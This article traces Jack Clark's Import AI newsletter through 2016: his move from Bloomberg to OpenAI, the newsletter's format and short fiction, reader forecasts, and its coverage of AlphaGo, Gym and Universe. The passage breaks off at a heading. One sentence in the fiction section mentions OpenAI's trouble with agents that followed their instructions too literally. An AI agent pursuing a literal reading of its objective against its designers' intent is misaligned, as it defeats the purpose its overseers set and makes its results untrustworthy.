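# Import AI in 2016: Jack Clark's newsletter and his move from Bloomberg to OpenAI

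## How did a Bloomberg reporter come to start Import AI and join OpenAI?

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, a technology journalist from England, published the first issue on 1 August 2016, around the time he left his job as a reporter in Bloomberg's San Francisco newsroom. Two weeks later he announced that he was joining OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory that few people outside the field had heard of. He continued the newsletter during more than four years at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, the AI company he later co-founded.

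### AI research in mid-2016

Most of the research Clark covered used neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers learned from data, rather than on rules written by a programmer. To build one that recognises flowers, an engineer feeds it a labelled photograph, compares its guess with the label, works out how to adjust each number so that the guess would have been slightly better, and repeats this with tens of thousands more photographs. In *Import AI*, Issue 4, Clark compared this process to plumbing. Liquid runs up through a stack of layers, each full of vessels joined by pipes, then washes back down and changes a number at each vessel on the way. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, and by 2016 it was the dominant approach in the field.

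A flower recogniser only labels photographs, but researchers were also putting a lot of effort into agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it. They usually train agents with reinforcement learning. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulation or some other piece of software. A reward function scores the result, and the training procedure makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. Nobody tells the agent which moves are right. In an Atari game, the points on the screen can serve as the reward. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program that the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind had trained partly in this way, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Clark covered the match for Bloomberg. Reinforcement learning also had industrial uses, and Clark (2016), in *Import AI*, Issue 1, pointed to Google's use of it to cut its data centres' power consumption.

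None of this amounted to general competence. Clark gave his first readers a puzzle from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of everyday understanding. In it, Joan thanks Susan for the help "she had given", and the reader has to work out who "she" is. People find this trivial, but Clark told his readers that a computer would probably get it wrong. Some weeks later, in Issue 8, he used Churchill's phrase "the end of the beginning" to describe the state of the field. He wrote that AI could save some electricity and do basic classification of images and sounds, but that it could not "really act independently of us in interesting ways".

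OpenAI was less than a year old. Its founders had announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would aim to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", in the words of the announcement carried by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. They promised to encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher, directed the research. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer at the payments company Stripe, held the same post at OpenAI. The backers included Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Business Insider's *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving to join Elon Musk's $1 billion AI company* (2016) put their support at over $1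 billion.

### From databases to neural networks

Clark reported on computing infrastructure before he covered AI. He has a degree in English literature from the University of East Anglia, and he worked for the technology site ZDNet and as a freelancer before joining The Register, another technology news site. He spent 19 months there covering data systems and cloud networks, according to *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company* (Roush, 2016), an item for a site that follows business journalists' careers. Much of that subject is known as distributed systems, meaning software that runs across many machines at once. Bloomberg hired him in August 2014 to cover Oracle, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Salesforce, which all sell computing to businesses, and he later moved on to Google and AI.

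In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Clark recalled that reporters like him who wrote about databases drew fewer readers, and that colleagues writing about Justin Bieber in effect paid for them. On the newsletter's current home page, Clark says he was "the world's only neural network reporter at Bloomberg" and, before that, "the world's only distributed systems reporter at The Register". Both titles are jokes, but they give a fair idea of how specialised his work was.

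The step from data centres to neural networks was also shorter than it looks, because deep learning needed so many machines. In Issue 10 Clark quoted Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, who reckoned that £20,000 would buy three machines for AI research, while companies typically ran experiments on hundreds or thousands. Clark had spent years writing about servers, so he was well placed to notice this demand for hardware. By his own account, he pitched a Bloomberg story saying that every AI research paper was using Nvidia chips, but left before he could get it published.

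Clark told the Nvidia story in June 2026 on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, in the episode *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. He also said that he spent two years at Bloomberg printing out research papers at the company's expense and graphing progress over time, including how well programs recognised images and how well agents played Atari games. Clark is the only source for the graphs, but Alistair Barr, then his editor, independently remembers his habit of reading papers. In *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016*, Barr (2025) recalls asking Clark how to learn more about AI and find better stories, and Clark telling him to "just read the research papers".

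His best-known article of that summer was "Artificial Intelligence Has a 'Sea of Dudes' Problem," which Bloomberg published in June 2016. The phrase "sea of dudes" came from Margaret Mitchell, a Microsoft researcher who estimated that in five years she had worked with about ten women and hundreds of men. The article also drew on attendance figures Bloomberg had obtained for the 2015 Montreal meeting of NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS), the main annual machine learning conference. Women made up 13.7% of attendees, according to Brown, in *AI world populated by a 'sea of dudes,' Gates says*.

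The article also argued that the imbalance would affect the technology itself. *The Challenge of Diversity in the AI World* (Scherer, 2016) quoted the central passage. According to that passage, programs learn from data sets, so a narrow data set produces a program with narrow abilities. For example, a speech recogniser trained only on stilted British English will struggle with slang from an American inner city. If the people who choose the data are all men, their machines will have a view of the world that is "narrow by default" and possibly biased.

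The claim about data is hard to dispute. The claim that who the researchers are affects what data they collect has weaker support. The evidence quoted is mostly Mitchell's testimony that gender affects "the types of questions that we ask", which is plausible, and she was in a position to know, but it is one person's experience. Bias can also come from the text that programs learn from. Issue 1 of the newsletter linked to research from Boston University and Microsoft on the gender stereotypes that programs absorb from ordinary written text, and a more diverse team that used the same text would have started with the same problem. Scherer wanted to take the argument further than Bloomberg had. He suspected that a more varied field would hold different ideas of what intelligence is, and added that he might be wrong.

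Clark returned to the number six months later. He reported in Issue 20 that women made up 15% of attendees at NIPS 2016, and called the rise "a barely perceptible step in the right direction". Attendance at the Women in Machine Learning workshop had meanwhile grown from 265 to 570. The workshop figure is a headcount, so it could double even though women's share of the main conference barely rose. By then Clark also had a connection to the workshop through OpenAI, which, he wrote in Issue 19, was sponsoring events there along with Microsoft.

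### The move, date by date

The documents of August 2016 give this order of events.

- 1 August: Clark publishes Issue 1. It has a one-line welcome and his personal email address, and nothing about Bloomberg or OpenAI.
- 2 August: Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg colleague, sends him a private message asking whether he has left the company. Clark says yes. He will announce it publicly "in a bit", spend a couple of months studying AI properly, and then leave journalism for something else connected to AI. Weisenthal read the exchange aloud on Odd Lots ten years later, and The Transcript Desk published an edited transcript.
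- 16 August: Clark announces on Twitter that he is joining OpenAI. OpenAI lists him among its new staff in a post headed *Team update*. Roush reports the move the same day and says Clark left Bloomberg "last week".
- 22 August: Clark tells his newsletter readers, in Issue 4, that he has joined OpenAI and will start "in a few weeks".

The sources disagree about when he left Bloomberg. The 16 August reference to "last week" puts his departure between about 8 and 12 August, but according to Clark's message he had already left by the 2nd. *How a Bloomberg reporter became a billionaire* (Roush, 2025) says he left journalism in 2015, which cannot be right, since he was still reporting for Bloomberg in June 2016. Of the two contemporary dates, the earlier has the advantage of coming from Clark himself, though his message is public only because Weisenthal read it out. Both could be right if Clark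 had resigned and stopped work by 2 August but stayed on the payroll for another week, but that is a guess. The documents support a departure between the end of July and 12 August, so it is uncertain whether Clark was still a Bloomberg employee when he sent out Issue 1.

The date he started at OpenAI is also uncertain. "A few weeks" from 22 August suggests September, while "a couple of months" of study from the start of August suggests October. He was certainly there by early December, when he used "we" when writing about OpenAI's product launches.

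Barr remembers Clark saying he was quitting to join OpenAI. If Barr is right, Clark had settled on the job before he resigned, and he wrote the first three issues knowing he would join OpenAI.

### Clark's reasons and Barr's objection

On the day of the announcement, Clark wrote on Twitter, "I'm joining OpenAI because AI is tremendously important". In a second post he said OpenAI could do immense good and achieve scientific breakthroughs along the way. Two weeks earlier he had written to Weisenthal that AI was "more important than anything else" and that he thought it best to arrange his life around that.

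In 2026 Clark told Odd Lots what had convinced him. His graphs of vision, sound, video and game-playing had all bent the same way, and he took this for the start of an exponential curve in a general-purpose technology. This account deserves some suspicion, because he turned out to be right and the host had just called his decision "one of the calls of the century". But the 2016 message is evidence that he believed something similar at the time. That belief is also compatible with his low opinion of existing systems in Issue 8, because a technology can be weak but improving fast. In the Odd Lots interview he also said he had expected steady improvement, not the extreme version some colleagues predicted, and that the automation of programming had surprised him.

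Barr thought the move was a terrible idea and told Clark so, on a bench overlooking San Francisco Bay. Clark had a fairly secure job on the team covering the largest technology companies. OpenAI was new and obscure, known mainly for its money from Musk, which Barr describes as uneven. Barr saw little direction in the organisation and no way for it to support itself except by asking Musk for more. He admits he also had a selfish motive, because Clark was good at covering Google and AI and Barr wanted to keep him.

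Most of Barr's objections were sensible given what an outsider could know in 2016. A nonprofit that intended to give away its research had no obvious income, and nobody could tell from the headline figure of $1 billion how much money its wealthy backers would actually provide, or when. But Barr was objecting to OpenAI in particular, while Clark's reasons for joining were mostly about AI. Someone who believes that a technology matters more than anything else can accept a real chance that his employer will fail, because he will still have spent the time inside the field. Clark's stated reasons don't explain why he had to leave journalism, since he already had a job writing about AI for a large audience. The Nvidia story he couldn't get published may help explain it, but he has not said that it was the reason.

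### The job and the newsletter

Clark's title at OpenAI was Strategy and Communications Director. In the *Team update*, Brockman and his colleague Jie Tang wrote that he would help with "community outreach, policy, communications, and strategy". Everyone else they listed was a researcher or an engineer, including Dario Amodei, a lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper Clark had written about as a reporter. Brockman and Tang introduced Clark by citing his articles on image generation, reinforcement learning for robots, memory networks (neural networks that can consult a separate store of facts) and diversity in the field.

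Clark described the job more plainly in Issue 4, writing that it "basically entails explaining AI to the world", by which he meant journalists, researchers, regulators and anyone else interested. This was close to his work at Bloomberg, except that his audience now included regulators and his employer had a stake in the subject. OpenAI's wording allows for a broader role, since a person who helps with strategy has a say in what the organisation does as well as in how it describes itself.

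No explanation from 2016 of why Clark started the newsletter has come to light, and Issue 1 doesn't give one. The newsletter's home page now has a statement of purpose, about making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to large numbers of people, but he wrote it after co-founding Anthropic, and it may not reflect what he had in mind years earlier. The timing suggests he may have wanted a place to write and a reason to read research papers, since he had just given up his outlet and was about to spend two months studying the field. The newsletter was not part of his new job, and he told readers in Issue 4 that he would keep writing it in his spare time.

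## What was in an issue, and how did the format change?

Issue 1 was about 385 words long, including the greeting and sign-off, and had eight items, most of them a few sentences with a link. Clark opened with generative adversarial networks (GANs) but didn't explain what they were. A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained together. One generates fake data, such as pictures of faces, and the other learns to distinguish the fakes from real examples, so each improves in response to the other. Clark quoted Yann LeCun, whom he described as "a jazz aficionado who has a day job" running Facebook's AI research, calling GANs the most interesting idea in machine learning in a decade. He also warned that GANs were unstable and hard to tune.

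The next item was the research on gender stereotypes in ordinary text. It was about word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words people use in similar ways. A program can then do arithmetic with words, and the paper Clark linked took its title from one such calculation, in which man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker. Clark commented that blaming the data for bias is the new "the dog ate my homework". A one-line quotation on fairness followed, then a note on reinforcement learning, with a prediction that it would eventually help run power grids. Layer normalization, a way of speeding up training, sounded to Clark like having cake and eating it. He also joked that the greatest achievement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group working on how to control superintelligent machines, was inventing the term "Vingean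 Reflection". The Winograd puzzle about Joan and Susan came next. The issue contained no fiction and closed with a recommendation for a Twitter account that used AI to make Benjamin Franklin smile.

The page is funny, but readers who didn't already know what a recurrent network was would have learned little from it. Clark made the subject much easier to follow in Issue 13, when he returned to normalization and had his OpenAI colleague Dario Amodei explain it. A program that recognises objects may make mistakes when the lights in a room flicker, even though nothing else has changed, and normalization helps it ignore that sort of variation.

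### Longer items and regular headings

| Issue | Archive date (2016) | Words | News items | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 August | about 385 | 8 | none |
| 10 | 3 October | about 900 | 7 | none |
| 17 | 21 November | about 2,000 | 11 | about 350 words |
| 22 | 27 December | about 1,400 | 11 | about 260 words |

Between August and October the newsletter more than doubled in length while covering one fewer item, because Clark wrote more about each one. The average item grew from about 45 words in Issue 1 to well over 100 by Issue 10. The number of items rose later, and the length varied from week to week.

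Most of the archive dates are Mondays, and the numbering fits a weekly schedule with no week missed, plus a special Issue 19.5 for the NIPS conference. The dates aren't perfectly reliable, though. The archive dates both Issues 7 and 8 to 19 September, but in Issue 8 Clark describes Issue 7's lead item as something he told readers "last week". He probably sent Issue 7 on 12 September, when it was due on a weekly schedule, and posted it to the website late.

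A few headings became recurring features. Clark used "Free data!" in Issues 2, 4 and 10 for data sets that companies had given away, such as seven and a quarter hours of motorway driving from the start-up Comma.ai. "Please build this for me" began in Issue 4 as a request for a website that would sharpen his low-resolution photographs. Such a site already existed, so he added a correction. In Issue 5 he asked for a tool to estimate how much training data a task would need, and in Issue 10 the request came from a Google engineering director who wanted better debugging tools.

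"AI Term of the week" did not last as long. In Issue 16 Clark used it to define catastrophic forgetting, which is when a neural network learns something new and abruptly loses what it had learned before. Three weeks later, in Issue 19, he reported on a DeepMind paper that tackled the problem by slowing down changes to the numbers in the network that matter most for old tasks. The term of the week in that issue was "Sabbath Mode", a setting on household appliances, and the heading did not appear again in 2016.

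In Issue 11, Clark told readers he was planning a separate newsletter for OpenAI, longer and more technical than Import AI, and asked what it should cover. In Issue 12, he instead added a section called "OpenAI bits&pieces" at the bottom of Import AI, with notes on a conference OpenAI had hosted and on research into language and robots. In Issue 13, he was still "vigorously digesting" the suggestions for the separate newsletter, and he didn't mention it again that year. The new section ran in every later issue of 2016 except Issue 14. It mostly kept his employer's news apart from the rest, but he also wrote about OpenAI's research elsewhere in the newsletter and put the launch of its Universe platform at the top of Issue 19.

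Starting with Issue 17, Clark also joined paragraphs with ellipses. He would report some news, then continue after the ellipsis with a related development or his own opinion. This let him add an argument to an item without starting a new item.

### One item taken apart

The longest item in Issue 17, "Parallel Invention Alert!", runs to about 500 words, more than the whole of Issue 1. In it, Clark reported that OpenAI and DeepMind had published very similar papers within about two weeks of each other. OpenAI's was *RL^2: Fast Reinforcement Learning Via Slow Reinforcement Learning*, and DeepMind's was *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*.

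Both papers address a problem with ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs a huge number of attempts to adjust an agent's weights (the numbers in its network) and has to start again with every task. The two laboratories wanted an agent that would already know how to learn a new task when it started one.

Suppose the task is a pair of slot machines, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone shuffles them before each round, so it's no use memorising "play the left machine". The method then works like this:

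1. The agent is a recurrent neural network, which means that some of its internal activity carries over from one step to the next and acts as a memory.
2. After each pull, the agent receives information about how it did, including whether it won.
3. A training algorithm plays many rounds and slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total winnings per round.
4. The training then stops and the weights stay fixed. In a new round the agent still gets better from one pull to the next, because its memory holds the results so far.

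An agent that can't see its winnings will win half the time on average, however long it plays. One that stays after a win and switches after a loss also wins half the time on its first pull, but on its second it has an 80% chance of being at the better machine, and so a 68% chance of winning (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Training can find this rule, or a better one, without anyone programming it, because agents that use their feedback win more. The slow learning changes the network's weights, and the resulting agent learns quickly using its memory. As Clark put it, different weights correspond to different learning algorithms, and different activations (the network's momentary activity) to different policies, or rules for choosing actions.

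Clark built up to that sentence in stages. He began with television and the telephone, which several people invented at about the same time. He then introduced the two papers and explained the idea twice, first in plain words and then after the phrase "Technically speaking". Next he gave an analogy in which a researcher can fit an AI's brain with either a specialised part that the AI calibrates for one problem or a more general part that it tunes for many. The analogy is the weakest stage because it leaves out the feedback that makes the method work. Clark also wrote of an AI optimising "its own learning machinery", which makes the agent sound more independent than it was, since an ordinary training algorithm written by people did the optimising.

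OpenAI had published first, but Clark added a note that the order was "not significant" because both projects had taken many months. This was fair to DeepMind, and he passed up an easy chance to boast about his employer. He didn't mention in the item that he worked at OpenAI. Regular readers knew from Issue 4, and in an earlier item in Issue 17 he had written that a Berkeley professor was spending most of his time "with us".

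Clark claimed more broadly that parallel invention was becoming more common, and said he used its frequency to judge how fast AI was speeding up. He listed more cases, including papers from Google Brain and DeepMind on the same technique within a week, and asked readers to send others. But a list of cases doesn't show that they are becoming more frequent. They would also increase if the field simply had more researchers reading the same papers, whether or not progress was faster. And one of his examples, lip-reading networks from DeepMind and Oxford, may not involve separate inventors, since Clark had described the lip-reading program LipNet in Issue 15 as joint work by the two institutions.

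A month later, in Issue 21, Clark was more careful. He discussed parallel invention alongside a paper by economists who found that ideas had become harder to find in fields such as semiconductors and drug design. He still thought AI was speeding up, but he pointed out that nobody knew how large the space of AI problems was or how the big ideas were spread across it. He again asked readers for better ways to measure progress.

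### Fiction by popular vote

The short stories began with a vote. Clark had asked whether people wanted something "crazy&weird" in the newsletter, and they said yes. Issue 17 carried the first story, and each regular issue for the rest of the year had one, which makes six:

- Issue 17, a factory in China, 2025: Software agents run endless simulations of an unlit production line, then pass the improvements on to its robots. They also invent products, which drones fly to a human focus group for approval.
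- Issue 18, an architect's office in Seattle, 2020: An architect shows a client a house whose walls change to match what she is wearing. She takes off her red scarf and the walls turn from blue to beige.
- Issue 19, a city street, 2020: A phone composes a song for a woman out of two photographs, her heart rate, the rain and a tweet about her lunch. She likes it, and she will never hear it again. A reader, Jack Galler, wrote this one.
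- Issue 20, Yosemite National Park, 2021: A mother makes her son switch off the drones filming their walk so that the family can listen to an owl. At Thanksgiving they have to explain to the grandparents why part of the video is missing.
- Issue 21, Beijing, 2022: A city-wide AI system sees crowds running and puts ambulances on alert. The cause is a pop star's surprise concert, which the star had announced to fans in a riddle made of emojis that the system can't solve.
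- Issue 22, New York, 2019: At two in the morning a developer tries to find out why his company's inventory system has started ordering staggering quantities of butter.

Some of these stories grew out of research in the same issue. In Issue 18, Clark covered a program that turns one kind of image into another, and a project that used it to redraw satellite pictures of Milan with buildings like those in Los Angeles. The story about the colour-changing house applies the idea to clothes and walls. In Issue 21, Clark described a Chinese start-up, DeepGlint, whose surveillance software could follow more than 40 people at once and flag anyone who started to run. That issue's story is even closer to the research, with a similar system that detects someone running and misinterprets it.

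The butter story appears just below an item on OpenAI's trouble with agents that followed their instructions too literally. But the fault Clark describes comes from chaining together ten applications by programmers with different habits, so it is as much a software management problem as an AI one. The item closest to the factory story is in Issue 12, which covered training robots in simulation before moving them to real machines. The music in Galler's story comes from GANs, though Issue 19 covers AI-generated images, not songs. The owl story has no obvious source in its issue.

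The stories vary a lot. The first has no characters and reads like a technical specification, while the owl story has a family, an event and a consequence in fewer than 250 words. Clark also changed the section's heading, from "Crazy&Weird" to "Weird&Crazy" in Issue 19.5 (which had the heading but no story), then to "Tech Micro Tales" in Issue 21, before settling on "Tech Tales" in Issue 22.

### What readers sent back

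In the week of the American presidential election, Clark asked his followers whether AI, the gene-editing technology CRISPR, or something else would have the biggest effect on the world over the next ten years. More than half of the 700 votes went to AI. He called the poll "terrifically biased and flawed", since his followers were mostly interested in AI, and ran it again with climate change as an option. AI and climate change then split the vote more evenly, with CRISPR behind them, which suggests that AI won its first majority partly because climate change wasn't an option.

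Readers also wrote in to disagree, most notably over a paper on criminality and faces. Jason Matheny of IARPA, an American research agency, sent a list of data sets. The most substantial contribution was about radiology. In Issue 20 Clark quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who had said in November that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, though he said it might take ten.

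Clark put the question to Jeff Chang, a reader and former radiologist who had co-founded a start-up. Chang "very grossly" estimated 15 years. He said radiologists move through a series of flat images and build a three-dimensional pattern from them in their heads, and that most diagnoses depend heavily on context.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Hinton was predicting when software would outperform radiologists, while Clark had asked Chang when it could replace them. A program could read scans better than a doctor for years before a hospital could do without the doctor. Hinton's ten years ended in November 2026. Chang's 15 end in late 2031, so it's too early to judge his estimate. Radiologists still have jobs in 2026, which makes the advice to stop training them look bad, but that doesn't show whether Hinton was right about accuracy.

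Issue 20 includes a similar gap in predictions about trucking. Truck drivers in focus groups thought self-driving vehicles might take 40 years to replace them, while the most conservative experts Clark spoke to said about 15. People who do a job know its complications, but they also have reasons to hope it will last. Chang had already left radiology, so that hope is less likely to explain his answer.

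### The format in 2026

A reader of the 2016 issues would recognise the newsletter today. *Import AI 482*, from 2026, opens with "Welcome to Import AI" and describes the newsletter as being about AI research, whereas Issue 1 described it as "about artificial intelligence". The title still lists the week's subjects, and each item's headline still ends in a colon. The ellipses also remain, but they now enclose a one-line comment between the headline and the summary. In Clark's *Import AI 480*, for example, the comment on an item about a company that turned a conjecture in quantum physics into a theorem is "An evocative taste of the singularity".

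The newsletter also still includes fiction. *Import AI 458* combined a long essay based on a lecture at Oxford with a story imagining a good outcome from the arrival of superhuman AI. The schedule has loosened. Weekly issues since August 2016 would have taken the numbering past 490 by the start of 2026, so Clark has skipped more than thirty weeks. In *Things will be weird. Be not afraid*, he now offers paying subscribers early access to special essays and the right to comment on posts, whereas readers in 2016 emailed him.

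More than 100,000 people read the newsletter every week, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Clark's *About* page gives a figure of 70,000, but it lists a different job title for him at Anthropic and is probably older. Neither page specifies whether its figure counts subscribers or people who open the email. The closest thing to an audience figure for 2016 is the 700 votes in the CRISPR poll, which came from Clark's followers, who may not all have read the newsletter.

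## How did it cover AlphaGo, OpenAI Gym and Universe?

Import AI started too late to cover two of the year's biggest events in reinforcement learning. Engelking reports in *Go, Go AlphaGo* that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. OpenAI released Gym, its toolkit for training agents, in April. Clark could cover the 5 December launch of Universe, a more ambitious platform for the same purpose, but by then he worked for OpenAI, which had built it.

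### AlphaGo, before and after the newsletter began

Clark was writing about AlphaGo for Bloomberg months before Issue 1. In *Google Computers Defeat Human Players at 2,500-Year-Old Board Game of Go* (2016), dated 27 January, he reported that Google had built the first AI software that learned the game and could beat some professionals. The evidence at that point was five games against Fan Hui, the reigning European champion. Google Research's announcement, *AlphaGo*, says the program won all five behind closed doors in London in October 2015. Google called this the first time a program had beaten a professional Go player, which is true of even games, though programs had already beaten professionals who gave them a head start. Lee Sedol, with 18 world titles, was a much harder test.

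Clark also interviewed Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, for Bloomberg. In an extract on the blog Afflictor, Hassabis says full AI is probably "many decades away", though he would be surprised if it took more than 100 years. Clark then asked whether he would donate a superintelligence to the United Nations. Hassabis said he thought it should be donated and that control of the technology should ultimately belong to the world, but people still had to work out how. In Issue 2, Clark wrote in one sentence that DeepMind would eventually like to donate its technologies to the UN. If the interview was his source, Clark left out Hassabis's doubts about how to do it and the fact that Hassabis was answering a question about the UN.

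The name AlphaGo doesn't appear in the 2016 issues. It first appears in Issue 24, in January 2017, after DeepMind had entered the program in online games under the name "Master". *Google’s AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia’s Go Champs* (Morris, 2017) covered the same run of victories. Clark wrote that AlphaGo had won all 60 games, noting in brackets that one was technically a draw because of a network fault. He spent the rest of the item asking why DeepMind hadn't chosen the name "Teacher", and didn't say how the program had changed since it played Lee.

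Clark covered DeepMind's work on speech, memory and robots in 2016, so timing is the most likely explanation for the lack of AlphaGo coverage. The match in Seoul was old news by August, and the "Master" games didn't begin until the last days of December.

### One loop in Gym

Clark wrote very little about Gym in 2016 and didn't explain how it worked. Issue 9 has a sentence on how Gym lets programmers connect an AI system to an environment, and Issue 13 has a note about a Korean organisation using it to train a walking robot.

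Every Gym environment exchanges information with an agent in the same way. In CartPole, one of Gym's simplest tasks, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep the pole on top of it upright.

1. The agent receives an observation made up of four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's speed, the pole's angle in radians and the speed at which the pole is turning. Suppose these are 0, 0, 0.05 and 0. Nothing is moving, and the pole leans about three degrees to the right.
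2. The agent picks an action, which is 0 for a push to the left or 1 for a push to the right. It picks 1.
3. The environment calculates the physics for the next fiftieth of a second and returns a new observation, roughly 0, 0.19, 0.05 and −0.28. The cart is now moving to the right and the pole has begun to swing back towards upright. The agent also gets a reward of 1 and a signal that the episode is still going.
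4. The loop repeats until the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. In the original version the episode also stops after 200 steps.

An agent that drops the pole on step 20 scores 20, and one that never drops it scores 200. In an Atari game, the observation is a picture of the screen and the actions are joystick moves, but the loop is the same. A researcher can therefore try one learning program on both tasks and compare the scores with other people's. In Issue 29, from 2017, Clark linked to a much harder task built on Gym, where the agent controls 16 muscles in a simulated pair of legs. It tries to walk as far as it can in five seconds, sending signals to the muscles every 10 milliseconds, or 500 times in all.

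### What Universe added

A programmer has to adapt a game to supply observations and rewards in the right form before anyone can use it in Gym. Universe was meant to remove much of this work. It ran an ordinary program in an isolated software container, and the agent used it much as a person uses a distant computer through remote-desktop software. The agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements.

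OpenAI launched Universe with about a thousand environments, including browser games and Grand Theft Auto V, and hundreds of them were ready for reinforcement learning. The others lacked something an agent needs, usually a reward. Someone had to write software to read a game's score from the screen and pass it to the agent as the reward.

The launch also included World of Bits, a project led by Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI. In Issue 21, Clark described it as a set of scenarios for teaching agents to operate computers and eventually to navigate the web. It had about 80 small browser tasks, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a mock email program. The harder tasks show why agents found it so difficult to learn in Universe. An agent that starts by clicking at random will sometimes hit the right button, but it will almost never open the right email, press reply, type a suitable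 answer and press send, so it gets no reward to learn from.

Another problem was that Universe ran programs in real time, which gave up part of simulation's big speed advantage over real robots. In Issue 5, Clark had pointed out that a computer can play a hundred games of Tetris in a few minutes.

Clark introduced Universe as a platform for "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence". Two months later, in Issue 28, he asked how to measure agents' progress now that they could train in Universe and several rival platforms. Measurement was one of Universe's two stated purposes, so his question suggests that the launch description promised too much.

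OpenAI retired Universe in 2018 and directed users to Gym Retro, a library of old console games. Volunteers took over Gym's maintenance, and since 2022 they have developed it as Gymnasium at the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit.

### From free software to virtual worlds

Clark saw Universe as part of a larger change in how AI companies competed, an argument he had been developing since before the newsletter began. *Google Sprints Ahead in AI Building Blocks, Leaving Rivals Wary* (2016), his July report for Bloomberg, covered frameworks, the software programmers use to build neural networks. Programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked Google's free framework, TensorFlow, about 3,000 times on its launch day and 27,873 times by 13 July. Its older rivals Theano and Torch each had less than a fifth as many bookmarks.

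To explain why a company would give such software away, Clark quoted Reza Zadeh, a former Google worker who ran an AI start-up. Google had once published papers about its data-processing systems but kept the code private. Employees at Yahoo used the papers to write Hadoop, a free alternative that became the basis of other companies' businesses. "They've learned from that," Zadeh said.

In Issue 6, Clark predicted that three or four frameworks would attract most users, and that their owners would find it easier to sell cloud services and spot people to hire. By Issue 18, after Amazon had backed the MXNet framework, he expected only one or two to survive. He was about right on the number, but most researchers eventually chose PyTorch, which Facebook had not yet released publicly.

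In Issue 9, he wrote that companies were moving from competing to release frameworks to competing to release interfaces that connect agents to environments, such as Gym. He expected an "arms race" to release the environments themselves would come next, and by the end of the year he had several examples.

StarCraft was the most ambitious target. Unlike Go, where both players see the whole board and take turns, StarCraft is a war game in which everyone moves at once, much of the map is hidden, and each player has to run an economy to pay for an army. Clark suggested in Issue 8 that it could be the next "grand challenge" for AI. Facebook had just published a paper on learning some troop movements, a small part of the game. By December, Facebook had released a tool for training StarCraft agents, and DeepMind was working with the game's publisher to turn StarCraft II into a research platform.

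Facebook also released CommAI-env, where everything happens through text. The tasks ranged from staying silent for a set time to navigating a world described in words. Facebook's researchers thought most of them were beyond existing learning programs, and invited readers to try a scrambled mode in which knowing English didn't help. Microsoft had turned Minecraft into a research platform called Malmo, and DeepMind planned to release DeepMind Lab, a 3D world previously known as Labyrinth.

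Grand Theft Auto V fits the argument less well. The researchers in Issue 12 trained a vision system for self-driving cars on screenshots from the game, along with depth information and object labels. It performed about as well as systems trained on real images, and Clark concluded that the barriers to entering the self-driving business were lower than people thought. But the researchers had used the game to produce a fixed dataset, and no agent learned by driving in it. Craig Quiter's DeepDrive, which Clark covered in Issue 14, is a better example because it used the game to develop software that drove, although a snowstorm in the game confused the software.

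### Hardware, data or environments?

An environment can generate endless experience, but researchers have to pay for the computers to run it. In Issue 10, Clark reported a disagreement between two Google researchers about how much access to hardware mattered. Nando de Freitas of DeepMind worried that companies ran experiments on far more machines than a modest research budget could buy. François Chollet, who wrote the popular Keras framework, replied that hardware was "the least of our worries" and that good open datasets in areas that matter were far more important. Clark mostly sided with de Freitas. He welcomed free data but wrote that it wasn't enough without the machines to use it.

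In Issue 19, Clark wrote that AI's "new strategic battleground" was environments and computation. He argued that fixed datasets had mattered most when researchers were training programs to label things, but that agents need environments to act in. He described the importance of data as "received wisdom", though he himself had called data "the crude oil of AI" in Issue 4, in August.

For several years, the part about datasets looked wrong. The biggest advance after 2016 came from language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous fixed collection of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, this way, without a virtual world. The part about computing power held up much better, because language models improved as companies spent more on training them. Chollet was right that data mattered, but the remark about hardware now looks wrong.

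AI companies had returned to environments by 2025. They were using reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and were buying simulated websites and office programs for their agents to practise in. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that looked at pictures of a web page and responded with clicks and typing, essentially as Universe agents had. The difference is that a language model has already learned what a reply button is for, so it succeeds often enough to improve from its rewards.

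That knowledge came from fixed text, so Clark's "rather than static datasets" goes too far. Companies needed the datasets first and the environments later. His prediction about competition eventually proved right, but agents trained from scratch in games did not bring that about on their own.

Researchers now compete for computing power even inside Google. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on AlphaGo, thought the company gave too little computing power to the later stages of training. Antonoglou saw reinforcement learning as the next frontier and left in 2024 with a DeepMind colleague, Misha Laskin, to found a start-up. When another DeepMind researcher, Anna Goldie, was preparing to leave, the company offered her more computing power to stay, but she left anyway.

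### Writing about an employer

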